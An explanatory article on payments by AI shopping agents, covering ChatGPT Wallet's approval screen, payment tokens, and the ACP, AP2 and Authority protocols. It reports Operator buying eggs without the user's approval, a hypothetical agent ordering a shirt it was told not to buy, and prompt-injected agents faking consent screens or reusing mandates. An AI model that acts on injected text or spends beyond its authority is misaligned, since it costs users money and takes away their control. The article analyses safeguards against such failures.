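The wallet works with *dots*, OpenAI's always-on AI agents (Reuters, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026). Each dot has its own browser and cloud computer, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide based on OpenAI's help pages and terms. At launch, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States aged 18 or older could use the wallet. They need an American credit card, and the wallet doesn't accept debit or virtual cards.

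### One purchase, step by step

The user adds a card once by entering its details in a secure form outside the chat. A payment company receives the full number, while OpenAI gets only a substitute number and a few details such as the last four digits. The card issuer may also ask the user to confirm that they want to link the card. Chase, for example, requires this in its own app.

A hotel booking would then go as follows:

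1. The dot picks a room and fills in the hotel's website up to the point of payment.
2. The user sees an approval screen with the merchant, the items, the total, the chosen card, any delivery details and the terms of any recurring charge.
3. The user presses "Approve" and passes a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiration date.
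5. The dot enters the token on the hotel's ordinary payment page, and the charge goes to the user's real card account.

Under OpenAI's terms, the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen. The user must approve again if anything important changes before payment. If the user approves a room at 380 and the price rises to 460 at checkout, the dot has to ask again.

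OpenAI's launch video shows why the approval comes so late. A user asks a dot for a gift costing about $100, and the dot suggests a set of herbs for $59.97 before tax. The user agrees to the herbs at that price in the chat, but sees and approves the final total of $66.30 only on the approval screen.

The procedure resembles dynamic linking in Europe, except that OpenAI's software, not the issuer, shows the purchase to the user. The user therefore depends on the agent provider to display the purchase accurately.

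### What remains protected

Neither the dot nor the merchant sees the real card details. If a malicious web page tricks the dot into revealing how it pays, the thief gets a substitute number. When the phone performs the face or fingerprint check, OpenAI doesn't receive the image or scan.

The dot also has no token to pay with until the user approves, even if the language model fails to follow an instruction to ask first.

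Users keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Merchants remain responsible for returns and customer service. Because the wallet accepts only credit cards, users also keep their dispute rights under Regulation Z.

These protections do not cover a bad choice by the agent if the merchant delivered the order correctly. The approval record may even weaken the user's position, because a user who pressed "Approve" under a total of 460 can hardly claim to the issuer later that the limit was 400.

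American Express might eventually fill this gap for its own customers. It has promised to cover agents' errors under its program for agents, and Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, called the wallet the first integration with that program.

A small drawback of the substitute number is that the last four digits on a receipt may differ from those on the user's card. This could cause confusion if hotel staff ask to see the card used for the booking.

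### Eggs without permission

OpenAI released an earlier agent, Operator, in January 2025. It used a web browser for its user, and its check on purchases depended on the model, which was supposed to ask before buying anything. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery.

Fowler gave Operator the logins for several grocery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen without asking. The purchase cost $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

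OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, The Washington Post reported, and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. In its safety report published at Operator's release, OpenAI had found that the model asked for confirmation when it should have 92% of the time on average, across 607 test tasks. At that rate, it would go ahead without asking about once in 12 times. The tests covered several kinds of risky action, so the rate for purchases alone may have differed.

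A separate approval step is a much better safeguard than a model that usually stops for approval. But the wallet protects only payments made through it, and Operator paid with a card that Instacart already had on file. If a user logs a dot in to a shop with a saved card, the wallet's security check alone would not prevent the same mistake. A cautious user would delete saved cards from any account the agent can access.

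Bookings without advance payment raise a similar problem. If a hotel accepts a non-refundable reservation without a card and collects payment at the desk, the agent can commit the user to the contract before the wallet is involved. An agent provider that wants approval to cover commitments as well as payments needs a second check before the agent presses the hotel's "book" button.

### The checkout inside ChatGPT

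OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, its first attempt at payments in ChatGPT, on September 29, 2025. American users could buy from U.S. Etsy sellers and some Shopify sellers without leaving the chat, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*.

Instant Checkout used the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open specification by OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. PayPal announced in October 2025 that it would adopt the protocol, as Digital Commerce 360's *OpenAI expands agentic commerce push* (2026) reported. But by March 2026 OpenAI had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), and it shelved the in-chat checkout.

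To sell through Instant Checkout, a merchant had to connect its systems to ChatGPT, directly or through Stripe. The wallet does not require such a connection because the dot uses the merchant's existing website much as a person would. OpenAI can therefore reach many more shops, but it loses some of the exact information that such a connection supplies.

### What a payment token can restrict

A payment token from a card network looks like an ordinary card number. When a merchant submits it, the network looks up the real card, checks any restrictions on the token and passes the charge to the issuer. Tokens in phone wallets usually come with a one-time code for each payment, but ordinary web forms have no field for that code. This is probably why ChatGPT Wallet's tokens have a security code and expiration date, which the dot can type into those forms.

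It is unclear whether the network also locks the wallet's token to the merchant and amount the user approved. If it does, a hotel approved for 380 could not charge 460. If it doesn't, the user would have to notice the overcharge and dispute it.

ACP's *shared payment token* has explicit restrictions. C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Powered by Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes tokens limited to specific amounts and merchants. In the version built with Stripe, a purchase works like this:

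1. The merchant's server creates a *checkout session*, a record of the items, delivery options and price, and ChatGPT displays it.
2. The user selects a payment method and presses "Buy".
3. ChatGPT asks Stripe for a token and specifies an *allowance*: one purchase, one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount in a given currency and an expiry time.
4. ChatGPT sends the token to the merchant, which uses it to request payment.
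5. Stripe checks the request against the allowance and refuses it if, for example, the amount is too high or the token has expired.

A token's maximum amount enforces the user's limit only if it is based on that limit rather than on the checkout total. In the over-budget booking, the checkout session shows 460, so a token made from that session would allow 460. This would stop the hotel from charging 500 but would not stop the agent from exceeding the user's limit. To enforce the limit, the software would have to set the maximum at 400 before the agent starts shopping.

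Visa and Mastercard can apply restrictions in their own networks, without relying on one payment processor. Visa's program for agents compares a purchase with the user's instructions before the issuer authorizes it. Mastercard's Agent Pay links a token to an agent registered with Mastercard and to the permission the cardholder gave that agent. According to Mastercard's guide for merchants, *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, American Express lets cardholders link their cards to particular agents, see all these links and review purchases that agents intend to make.

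| System | Restrictions on the payment | Who enforces them | How the merchant recognizes the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | The approval covers one purchase; any limits on the token itself are unclear | OpenAI, by requesting a new approval after important changes | Signed web requests |
| ACP shared payment token | One merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Stripe or another payment processor | A direct connection from OpenAI |
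| Visa's agent program | The cardholder's instructions, such as a merchant or maximum amount | Visa | Signed messages under the Trusted Agent Protocol |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A registered agent and the cardholder's permission | Mastercard | Signed web requests |

A token limited to this hotel and $380 would still pay for the non-refundable booking.

### How merchants recognize agents

Shops have spent years building defenses against automated buyers, such as programs that grab concert tickets. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* explains that agents using ordinary websites face puzzles meant to exclude software and limits on how quickly a visitor may load pages. A change in page layout can also break a purchase without warning.

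OpenAI asks merchants to use Web Bot Auth, a method of signing requests to websites, to recognize its agents and let them through. OpenAI holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. Its agent signs each request with the private key, and the merchant's software checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same method.

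ACP requires less guesswork because merchants expect ChatGPT to connect directly. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to accept traffic from the IP addresses that OpenAI publishes.

Recognizing the agent does not guarantee that the payment will succeed. The request may still come from a cloud computer when the merchant's fraud software expects a person's phone. In its guide for businesses, OpenAI therefore asks merchants to make sure their fraud systems read the user information sent with each request. OpenAI is also working with the fraud prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) warns that fraud filters may still reject legitimate purchases.

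### Merchants that refuse

Some merchants identify agents in order to block them. United Airlines said two days before the wallet's launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*). United's policy also restricts agents that reach it through travel agencies and comparison sites (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Users who want an agent to book both a flight and a hotel may therefore have to buy the plane ticket themselves.

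Merchants can have good reasons to refuse. If an agent misreads a fare rule, the airline has to handle the resulting complaints and refund requests, even if it displayed the rule correctly. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in refusing, since it develops its own shopping assistant and a tool that buys from other shops, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI launches Instant Checkout for ChatGPT with Stripe partnership*. PPC Land also cites research from September 2025 suggesting that most large British and American retailers welcomed agents.

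Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that it had told Perplexity to keep off its site, and accused the company of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction that barred the agent from Amazon customers' accounts. The judge found strong evidence that the agent had entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The federal appeals court then put the injunction on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

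The judge's reasoning would limit what any approval screen can achieve. A user can authorize an agent to act and pay, but that may not give the agent a right to enter the merchant's website. Signed requests make it easier for a merchant to admit or exclude honest agents. If many large merchants refuse, agent providers will be tempted to hide what their software is, which would make fraud harder to detect.

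### Should every purchase need approval?

OpenAI does not plan to require approval of every purchase forever. It expects users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting limits on spending, purchase categories or time periods. Users would approve these purchases in advance, with a biometric check and a clear record of the authorization. This standing permission would resemble the British bank consents but could also be limited by purchase category.

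Wagman likewise argues that an agent that must always ask for approval is just a faster checkout button. This criticism is strongest when the user can't answer in time, for example when a good hotel room may sell out overnight. An agent that buys many small items could also interrupt its user all day.

For larger purchases, Wagman underrates the work the agent does before asking for approval. Comparing hotels in Lisbon might take a person an hour, while checking the chosen room takes less than a minute. A user who approves five purchases a week, at 20 seconds each, spends under two minutes on approvals and keeps most of the benefit of delegation.

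Approval also protects against mistakes that no preset limit covers. In Wagman's example of a family holiday, an airline's agent makes a counteroffer without checked bags. Neither a $5,000 budget nor a "travel" category would block this offer, but a parent might notice the missing bags on a final screen.

Another reason to keep approval is that the user now usually bears the loss when an agent stays within budget but buys the wrong thing. As long as that is the case, the user should have a chance to prevent the loss.

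The user's final approval also limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. The agent could still propose a fraudulent purchase, but it would have to get the user to approve it. Steele cites OpenAI's admission that its models had committed security breaches as one reason customers may hesitate.

Approval protects users only if they read the screen, and many may stop reading it after dozens of correct purchases. This weakens the case for requiring approval of every purchase, since being asked to approve a $4 coffee may make users less attentive when they are asked to approve a $380 room.

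Wagman's proposed alternative is more careful than a spending limit. The user's permission would record priorities, acceptable trade-offs and when the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". For the Lisbon trip, the agent could book a refundable room within the budget without asking, but would have to ask about anything else. OpenAI's planned limits on spending, category and time would stop the over-budget booking but not the nonrefundable one.

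Commercial incentives could also affect how far users should trust the agent. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not taking a share of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman thinks business models may change. If OpenAI later earned a commission from hotels, the approval screen would need to disclose it.

### What the screen would have to show

The wallet's screen shows the most important fact about the over-budget booking, the total of 460. A user who remembers the limit can refuse, but one who gave the instruction days earlier or has several trips in progress may not remember it. The screen should therefore repeat the instruction and state the difference, for example "60 over your limit of 400".

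The screen should also show the amount charged to the card now and the total the user will owe. If a room costs 390 and the hotel collects 16 in city tax at the desk, the card charge looks acceptable although the stay costs 406.

An attentive user could approve the non-refundable booking, because cancellation terms are not among the details Park lists for the approval screen. "Double room, two nights, $380" looks exactly like what the user asked for. The user might see the terms if the item's name included them, as in "double room, non-refundable".

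| Sample booking | What the wallet's screen lists | What it should add |
|---|---|---|
| Over-budget | The total of 460 | The limit of 400, the difference, and any charges due at the hotel |
| Non-refundable | The hotel, the room and the total of 380 | The last day for free cancellation, the amount and form of the refund, and a warning that the user asked for a refundable room |

An extra field would help only if it were correct. Merchants don't have to connect their systems to the wallet, so the dot presumably has to read the terms on the hotel's website. If it misreads them, it may put "refundable" on the approval screen for a nonrefundable room, and the user will approve terms that aren't in the contract. The record would then help the user in a claim against OpenAI, but the hotel could still rely on the terms it displayed.

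ACP handles this better. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the merchant's server returns the checkout options and messages that ChatGPT should show the user. A hotel could supply its cancellation terms this way, so the agent would not have to interpret a web page. For purchases through ordinary websites, the wallet could at least display the hotel's exact wording beside the dot's summary and avoid labeling a room refundable when it finds no cancellation deadline.

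## Signed permissions with limits: the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers both the order and the payment. The user signs limits on what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The merchant and the payment companies then check the agent's order against those limits before the sale goes through. By comparison, a British bank can enforce a price limit but cannot see which room the payment is for, and ChatGPT Wallet relies on the user to notice bad terms.

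Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with PayPal and other companies. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025) describes three kinds of signed record in the first version: one for a cart the user had approved, one for conditions under which the agent could buy later, and one that told card issuers an agent was involved. On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, announced that Google had given it the protocol (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). Version 0.2, which appears to be the latest, came out at the same time. The alliance presents purchases in the user's absence as the key addition in version 0.2, although the first version already had a record for them.

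AP2 is not yet a FIDO standard and may change a good deal before it becomes one. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, a working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa will evaluate and develop both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard design. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, explains that AP2 defines how a user delegates a purchase and how companies pass that permission along, while Verifiable Intent defines how a bank or merchant can confirm that permission independently.

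### Mandates, signatures and hashes

A *digital signature* shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. The signer makes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a record. Changing even one character of the record produces a different string. If one record contains the hash of another, nobody can replace the second record undetected.

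AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the protocol's two signed records *mandates*. The checkout mandate, for the merchant, covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate, for the companies that handle the money, covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment. Either kind is *closed* if it names one final purchase and *open* if it states limits within which the agent can choose. A user who signs a closed mandate approves that purchase, while a user who signs an open one gives the agent standing permission to act within its limits.

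### Five roles, and one screen without a language model

AP2 divides the work among five roles:

- The *shopping agent* searches, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The *merchant*, here a hotel, sets the price and checks that the agent may buy these items.
- The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment after checking that the agent may use it.
- The *merchant payment processor* collects the money and checks that the payment belongs to this order.
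- The *Trusted Surface* is the screen on which the user reads the mandates and consents to them.

One company can fill several roles. An agent provider could, for example, also run the wallet and the consent screen.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in a message takes control of a language model. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker. The shopping agent normally runs on a language model, and the merchant and payment companies may use them too. But every check of a mandate must run in ordinary code, which gives the same answer each time, and the Trusted Surface may not contain a language model.

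If a hijacked model controlled the consent screen, it could show the user a refundable room at 380 and submit a different room at 460 for signature. The user's fingerprint would then authorize an order the user had never seen. Ordinary code can display the same fields it signs and keep the signing key out of the agent's reach.

AP2 supports two arrangements that give merchants a reason to trust the signature. In the first, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, which the Trusted Surface uses to sign. In the second, the agent provider runs the screen and signs with its own key, and each merchant decides which providers to trust. The second arrangement is simpler because users need no credential, but the signature proves only that the provider vouches for the user's consent. This is weaker evidence in a dispute about the provider's own software.

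### When the user is present

If the user is available to approve the final order, a hotel booking goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the hotel returns a signed checkout containing the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash of the hotel's checkout.
3. The Trusted Surface shows them to the user, who consents with a fingerprint, for example. The Trusted Surface then signs both.
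4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel confirms that the order has not changed and asks its processor to collect the money.
6. The processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order.

The shared hash ties a payment's authorization to the whole order, much as dynamic linking ties it to an amount and a payee. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the merchant's shopping software, but a sample in the documentation includes a 30-day return policy. A hotel could likewise include its cancellation terms. Because it would have signed them, it could not later claim that stricter terms applied.

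The user still has to see those terms. The documentation's sample confirmation screen, for a $150 pet rabbit, lists the merchant, item, quantity and prices but no return policy, which ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen also omits.

### When the user is absent

A user who wants the agent to buy later signs open mandates instead:

1. The agent turns the instruction into limits, drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and repeats back to the user what it expects to buy.
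2. The user reads the limits on the Trusted Surface and consents. The Trusted Surface signs both mandates, which also contain the agent's public key and normally an expiry time.
3. The user leaves. The agent searches, fills a cart and gets a signed checkout from the hotel.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own secret key.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, compares them, and issues a token if the payment is within the limits.
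6. The hotel receives the token with the open and closed checkout mandates, and compares those in the same way before it takes payment.

A thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's secret key. AP2 also recommends that a mandate expire as early as possible while still leaving the agent time to finish. The samples in the documentation expire after one hour, which would be long enough to book a room for tonight but not to wait for a lower price.

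The agent must show each company only the parts of an open mandate that the company needs for its check. If the user would accept any of three hotels, the chosen hotel learns that it is on the list but not which other hotels are.

A bank's own rules still apply to payments made within signed limits. In Europe, for instance, an open mandate does not provide the dynamic linking that a card issuer may need.

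### The Lisbon instruction as two open mandates

Version 0.2 defines ten types of limit: two for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates. Suppose the trip is priced in euros and the agent has already found three suitable hotels. The instruction could then become these two records:

| Mandate | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Type of record | mandate.checkout.open.1 |
| Open checkout | Allowed merchants | Hotels A, B and C |
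| Open checkout | Line items | One item from a list of three room offers |
| Open checkout | Agent's key and expiry | The agent's public key; midnight tonight |
| Open payment | Type of record | mandate.payment.open.1 |
| Open payment | Amount range | At most 40000, currency EUR |
| Open payment | Allowed payees | Hotels A, B and C |
| Open payment | Allowed payment instruments | The user's credit card |
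| Open payment | Reference | The hash of the open checkout mandate |
| Open payment | Agent's key and expiry | The same key; midnight tonight |

The maximum is 40000 because AP2 counts this limit in cents. The documentation's definition requires a whole number of cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50. A programmer who followed the example and wrote 400 would set a limit of four euros instead of 400, so the mistake would not let the agent overspend.

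The other four types of limit cover the payment date, which companies may start a bank transfer, how often purchases may repeat and their total cost.

None of the ten types covers the dates of the stay or the right to a refund. The sample instruction from AP2's first version had a true-or-false value for refundability, but version 0.2 defines no such limit. Both conditions therefore have to go into the list of room offers. This works if the hotel gives each combination of room, dates and cancellation terms its own identification number, since the list can then contain only refundable offers for the right nights. If the refundable and non-refundable rates share a number, the list can't allow one without the other.

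The list also takes away much of the agent's freedom, because the agent has to find acceptable offers before the user signs. The user can't sign first and have the agent search overnight for any refundable room in Lisbon. The same problem arises in one of the documentation's examples, where a shopper wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. A payment mandate can include the $1,000 limit, but "close to the main stage" would have to become a list of particular tickets, which may not be on sale yet.

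The cart must contain every line item the mandate requires and nothing else, so a hotel could not add a breakfast package as a separate item. This check can be hard to program when one item could meet more than one requirement. Suppose a family wants two rooms and will accept a double or a twin for the first, but only a double for the second. The hotel offers one of each. A program that counts the double as the first room will have only the twin left for the second and wrongly reject the order. The documentation suggests a *maximum flow* calculation, a standard method that considers all possible pairings together. Here it can match the twin to the first room and the double to the second. The order passes because the number of matches equals both the number of rooms wanted and the number in the cart.

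A company can also define a new limit by giving it a unique name, a set of fields and a rule for checking it. A limit for hotel bookings might require a full refund to the original card until 24 hours before arrival. The hotel's checkout would have to state its terms in a matching form. Any company that does not recognize a limit must treat it as failed, so a hotel cannot sell the room if its software does not recognize the refund limit.

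### The two bookings under these checks

In the over-budget booking, the agent signs a payment mandate for 46000 cents. The credential provider compares this with the user's limit of 40000 and refuses to issue a token. The agent then can't complete the booking, because the hotel expects the token together with the checkout mandate. The refusal therefore normally comes before there is a contract, whereas a bank may refuse a payment after the agent has committed the user.

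| Check | Over-budget booking, 460 | Non-refundable booking, 380 |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider compares the amount with the limit | Fails | Passes |
| Credential provider checks the payee and the card | Passes | Passes |
| Hotel compares the room with a list of refundable offers | Passes, if the agent gets that far | Fails |
| The same, if one number covers both rates | Passes, if the agent gets that far | Passes |
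| Hotel applies a special refund limit | Passes, if the agent gets that far | Fails, or the hotel calls the user back |

The amount limit applies only to the payment. If the agent reserves a room at 460 and the guest pays at the desk, there may be no payment mandate to check, and neither of the two checkout limits concerns price. The amount limit also does not cover city tax that the hotel collects at the desk.

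AP2 sends the spending limit to the payment companies but not to the hotel, unless the hotel processes its own payments. This keeps the hotel from raising its price to match the limit. But the user then can't argue that the hotel knew the limit, which would have helped the user under agency law. A refund condition in the checkout mandate is sent to the hotel, so for the non-refundable booking the user gets both the technical check and the stronger legal position.

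### Calling the user back

A merchant that cannot tell whether an order meets the user's limits can require the user to decide. It returns an "unresolved constraint" error, which switches the purchase from the absent mode to the present mode. The Trusted Surface then shows the user the final order, and the user either signs closed mandates or declines. The credential provider can do the same. The documentation gives the example of a merchant that is unsure it can meet the request because the user did not ask for a specific product.

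This is a form of staged authority in which doubt, rather than the cost of a mistake, triggers the request for approval. A non-refundable room on the list raises no doubt, so the agent can book it without further approval. The user isn't asked about an order that clearly breaks a limit either. The company returns a final error, and a user who would have gladly paid 460 hears about it only if the agent asks for a new mandate.

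A hotel has little reason to call the user back when its software has found no problem, because doing so delays the sale and may lose it. The risk of later complaints gives the hotel some reason to do it anyway, but probably not much if the signed records would protect it in a dispute. For purchases that are hard to undo, it would be safer for the user's own mandate to require the callback. For example, a special limit could allow only refundable rates unless the user has signed the final order.

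### Receipts and evidence in a dispute

The hotel answers each checkout mandate with a signed receipt, and the processor does the same for each payment mandate. Each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate, the time, and either an error code or the number of the order or payment.

In a dispute, an investigator can collect both mandates and both receipts, check the signatures, recompute the hash of the hotel's checkout and confirm that all four records belong to the same order. If the hotel sold a non-refundable rate when the open checkout mandate listed only refundable ones, the records would show that the hotel had received the condition and failed to apply it. If the list included the non-refundable rate, they would show that the hotel followed the mandate and that the problem arose when someone wrote the list.

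AP2 supplies this evidence but leaves others, such as the card network, to decide who pays. The evidence may not help much in a card dispute, because the usual chargeback grounds do not cover an agent's breach of its instructions. The specification also sets no rules for how long companies must keep the records or how anyone retrieves them. An issuer may hold the payment mandate but not the checkout mandate, through which the cancellation terms can be found. The hash that the two mandates share could serve as a reference number for requesting the checkout mandate, but version 0.2 provides no method for doing so. The framework that EMVCo is developing for card payments, which PYMNTS reported in October, might eventually provide one.

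In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, shows why linked records matter. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent provider has the instruction and the payment company has the charge. Each record is accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Under AP2, the user would have signed no mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused the order. A shop that accepted a saved card through its ordinary website would not have noticed anything wrong.

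The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with limited, revocable authority from a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. The institute's first proposed project on agent identity covers agents inside organizations and leaves consumers' shopping agents for later.

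### Whether the agent understood

AP2 does not specify how an agent turns an instruction into limits, and many mistakes will probably happen at this step. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes an agent that buys a $380 flight to Denver International when the user meant a regional airport, even though the purchase meets every limit in the mandate. The article argues that a signature can prove what the agent bought but not that it was what the user meant, and that a better signature scheme will not change this.

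The best reply is that the user signs the agent's interpretation before the agent can act on it. If the agent has dropped the word "refundable", the limits shown on the Trusted Surface won't include it, and the user can notice the omission while correcting it is still free. tianpan.co itself recommends showing the limits to the user. Luitel, in Stuff, proposes the same and adds that the agent provider should keep the original request, so that an investigator could compare it with the limits. If the request contained "refundable" and the limits did not, the error happened in the provider's software.

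This reply is convincing for mistakes visible on the screen. If the limits named Denver International, a user who wanted the other airport could object. The reply is weaker for omissions, since people are probably better at spotting a wrong price than a missing condition. A limit can also be ambiguous in the same way as the request, because the user and the agent may interpret "Denver" as different airports.

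Signing may even hurt the user. Google Cloud describes a shopper who wanted teal shoes, saw blue ones and approved them anyway, and concludes that the shopper is responsible. That seems fair when the shopper saw a picture of the shoes. It would be harsher on a user who signed a list of ten fields without noticing that an eleventh was missing. Mehrotra names the user, the merchant and the issuer as examples of parties that remain accountable in AP2, but does not mention the agent provider, whose software wrote the list.

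A better screen would show the user's original sentence beside the limits and mark any part that no limit covers. For the Lisbon trip, it might warn that no shop will check the "refundable" requirement. Version 0.2 defines no mandate field for the original sentence, so the provider would have to store it. The user should also get a copy, since the dispute may be with the provider.

### Withdrawal, delegation and repeated use

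An open mandate stays valid until it expires, even if the user changes their mind. AP2 recommends that shopping agents notify users of purchases and let them manage their active mandates, but it does not require merchants or payment companies to check whether a user has withdrawn a mandate. Unlike a British bank customer, who can cancel a permission at the bank, an AP2 user depends mainly on the agent's own software and a short expiry. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, includes the power to revoke authority at any time among the work still to be done.

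Version 0.2 also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another. Because an open mandate contains one agent's key, a travel-booking agent can't hand the mandate to a second agent that specializes in hotels. The user could sign a new mandate for the second agent, or the first agent could make the purchase on the second one's advice. Both options are less convenient than delegation, but they keep the user's limits in place.

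Reuse of a mandate is a more serious problem. Suppose a hijacked agent takes the mandate for one room and sends closed mandates to hotels A and B at once, each for 380. Both orders are within the limit of 400, and neither hotel can see the other's, so the user is billed 760 for two rooms.

Under AP2, an agent may reuse an open mandate only after it receives a receipt rejecting its previous attempt. The agent's own software must enforce this rule, although AP2 otherwise treats that software as a possible attacker. The documentation therefore suggests putting ordinary code between the language model and the agent's key, so that the model can't sign a second order by itself. AP2 also lets payment companies reject the second order but doesn't require them to. Requiring the credential provider to reject it would be safer, because the provider sees both requests if they use the same card.

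For repeated purchases, a user can add a budget to the payment mandate. The payment passes if

s + a ≤ B

where s is the amount already spent under the mandate, a is the new payment and B is the budget. Suppose a user who travels to Lisbon every month sets a budget of 1,000 and the agent has spent 380. A second booking at 380 brings the total to 760 and passes. A third would bring it to 1,140 and fail.

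The calculation can go wrong if the second and third requests arrive at the same time. Two computers may each read 380 as the amount spent, calculate a new total of 760 and approve the payment. AP2 requires the company to add each payment to the total after approving it, but does not specify how to handle simultaneous requests.

Each budget also covers only one open mandate. A user who signs separate mandates of 400 for a hotel, 300 for a flight and 200 for a car has allowed the agent to spend 900, even if they meant to spend only 700 on the whole trip. Version 0.2 has no limit on the total across mandates, so the user would also need a limit on the card or account.

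### Reserving the money first: the Authority Protocol

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a system that sets money aside before each payment. They are executives of ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment services, and they designed their Authority Protocol mainly for organizations. It applies to payments by employees as well as by AI agents. A payment by an agent goes through these steps:

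1. The agent proposes a payment. The system writes out its details, such as the payee, the amount and the payment method, in a fixed format and computes a hash.
2. Ordinary code checks the payment against the agent's permission and confirms that the permission is still current.
3. The system reserves the amount against the agent's limits.
4. If the payment goes beyond what the agent may do alone, a person with their own authority over such payments approves that exact hash.
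5. The system repeats its checks and issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within minutes.
6. Software at the payment system recomputes the hash, uses up the credential and sends the payment.

The reservation prevents the simultaneous requests from both passing. The system handles competing requests one at a time and, in effect, applies the rule

s + r + a ≤ B

where r is the amount it has reserved for payments still in progress. In the Lisbon example, the first of the two requests reserves 380. The second then fails, because 380 spent, 380 reserved and 380 requested come to 1,140. If the first payment falls through, the system releases the reservation.

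In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, a company's purchasing agent may pay approved cloud service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. If two requests for $4,000 arrive when $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains, only one gets its reservation. If a traveler put the hotel, flight and car under one such permission, the same method would keep the whole trip under 700.

The Authority Protocol also accounts for changes in permissions. The system must look up the current state of the agent's permission for a high-risk payment, but can rely on a recent signed copy for a routine one. The lookup would have protected the company that lowered its limit for server hardware during a negotiation, if the purchase counted as high-risk.

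A person must approve when the agent proposes a new payee, a changed bank account, an amount above its limit or an irreversible payment method. In the example, a $50,000 invoice from a new supplier needs two human approvals, which apply only to that invoice and don't change the agent's limits. This is close to the staged authority a designer would want, but the list omits irreversible contracts. The agent could pay by card for a non-refundable room at an approved hotel without approval, unless the organization added a rule about cancellation terms.

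The paper describes a design and reports no tests or figures from actual use. Banks and card networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so each payment system would need an adapter. The reservation works only for payments that pass through the system, so if the agent can use a card saved on a shopping site, that spending doesn't count toward the total.

AP2 protects privacy in a way that makes spending totals harder to enforce. To enforce a total, one company has to know about every payment that counts toward it. AP2 divides the information so that the hotel sees the order, the payment companies see the amount, and neither needs to see everything the agent does. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds single-use enforcement to AP2's mandates. This should stop one mandate from paying for two rooms, but would not by itself cap spending across several mandates.

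For a consumer, the card issuer may be the most practical party to track the agent's total spending. It already sees every charge on the card and reduces the available credit when it approves one, before the money moves. If it did the same with a separate allowance for the agent, it could cap spending on the whole trip without learning which hotel rooms the user had considered. It would still need the checkout mandate, or confirmation from someone who had checked it, to know whether the room was refundable.

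## Stablecoin payments that cannot be reversed

Nobody can reverse a stablecoin payment, so users have to rely on limits that apply before the money moves. With a card, the issuer can refuse an agent's charge before it goes through, and the card network can sometimes reverse it afterwards.

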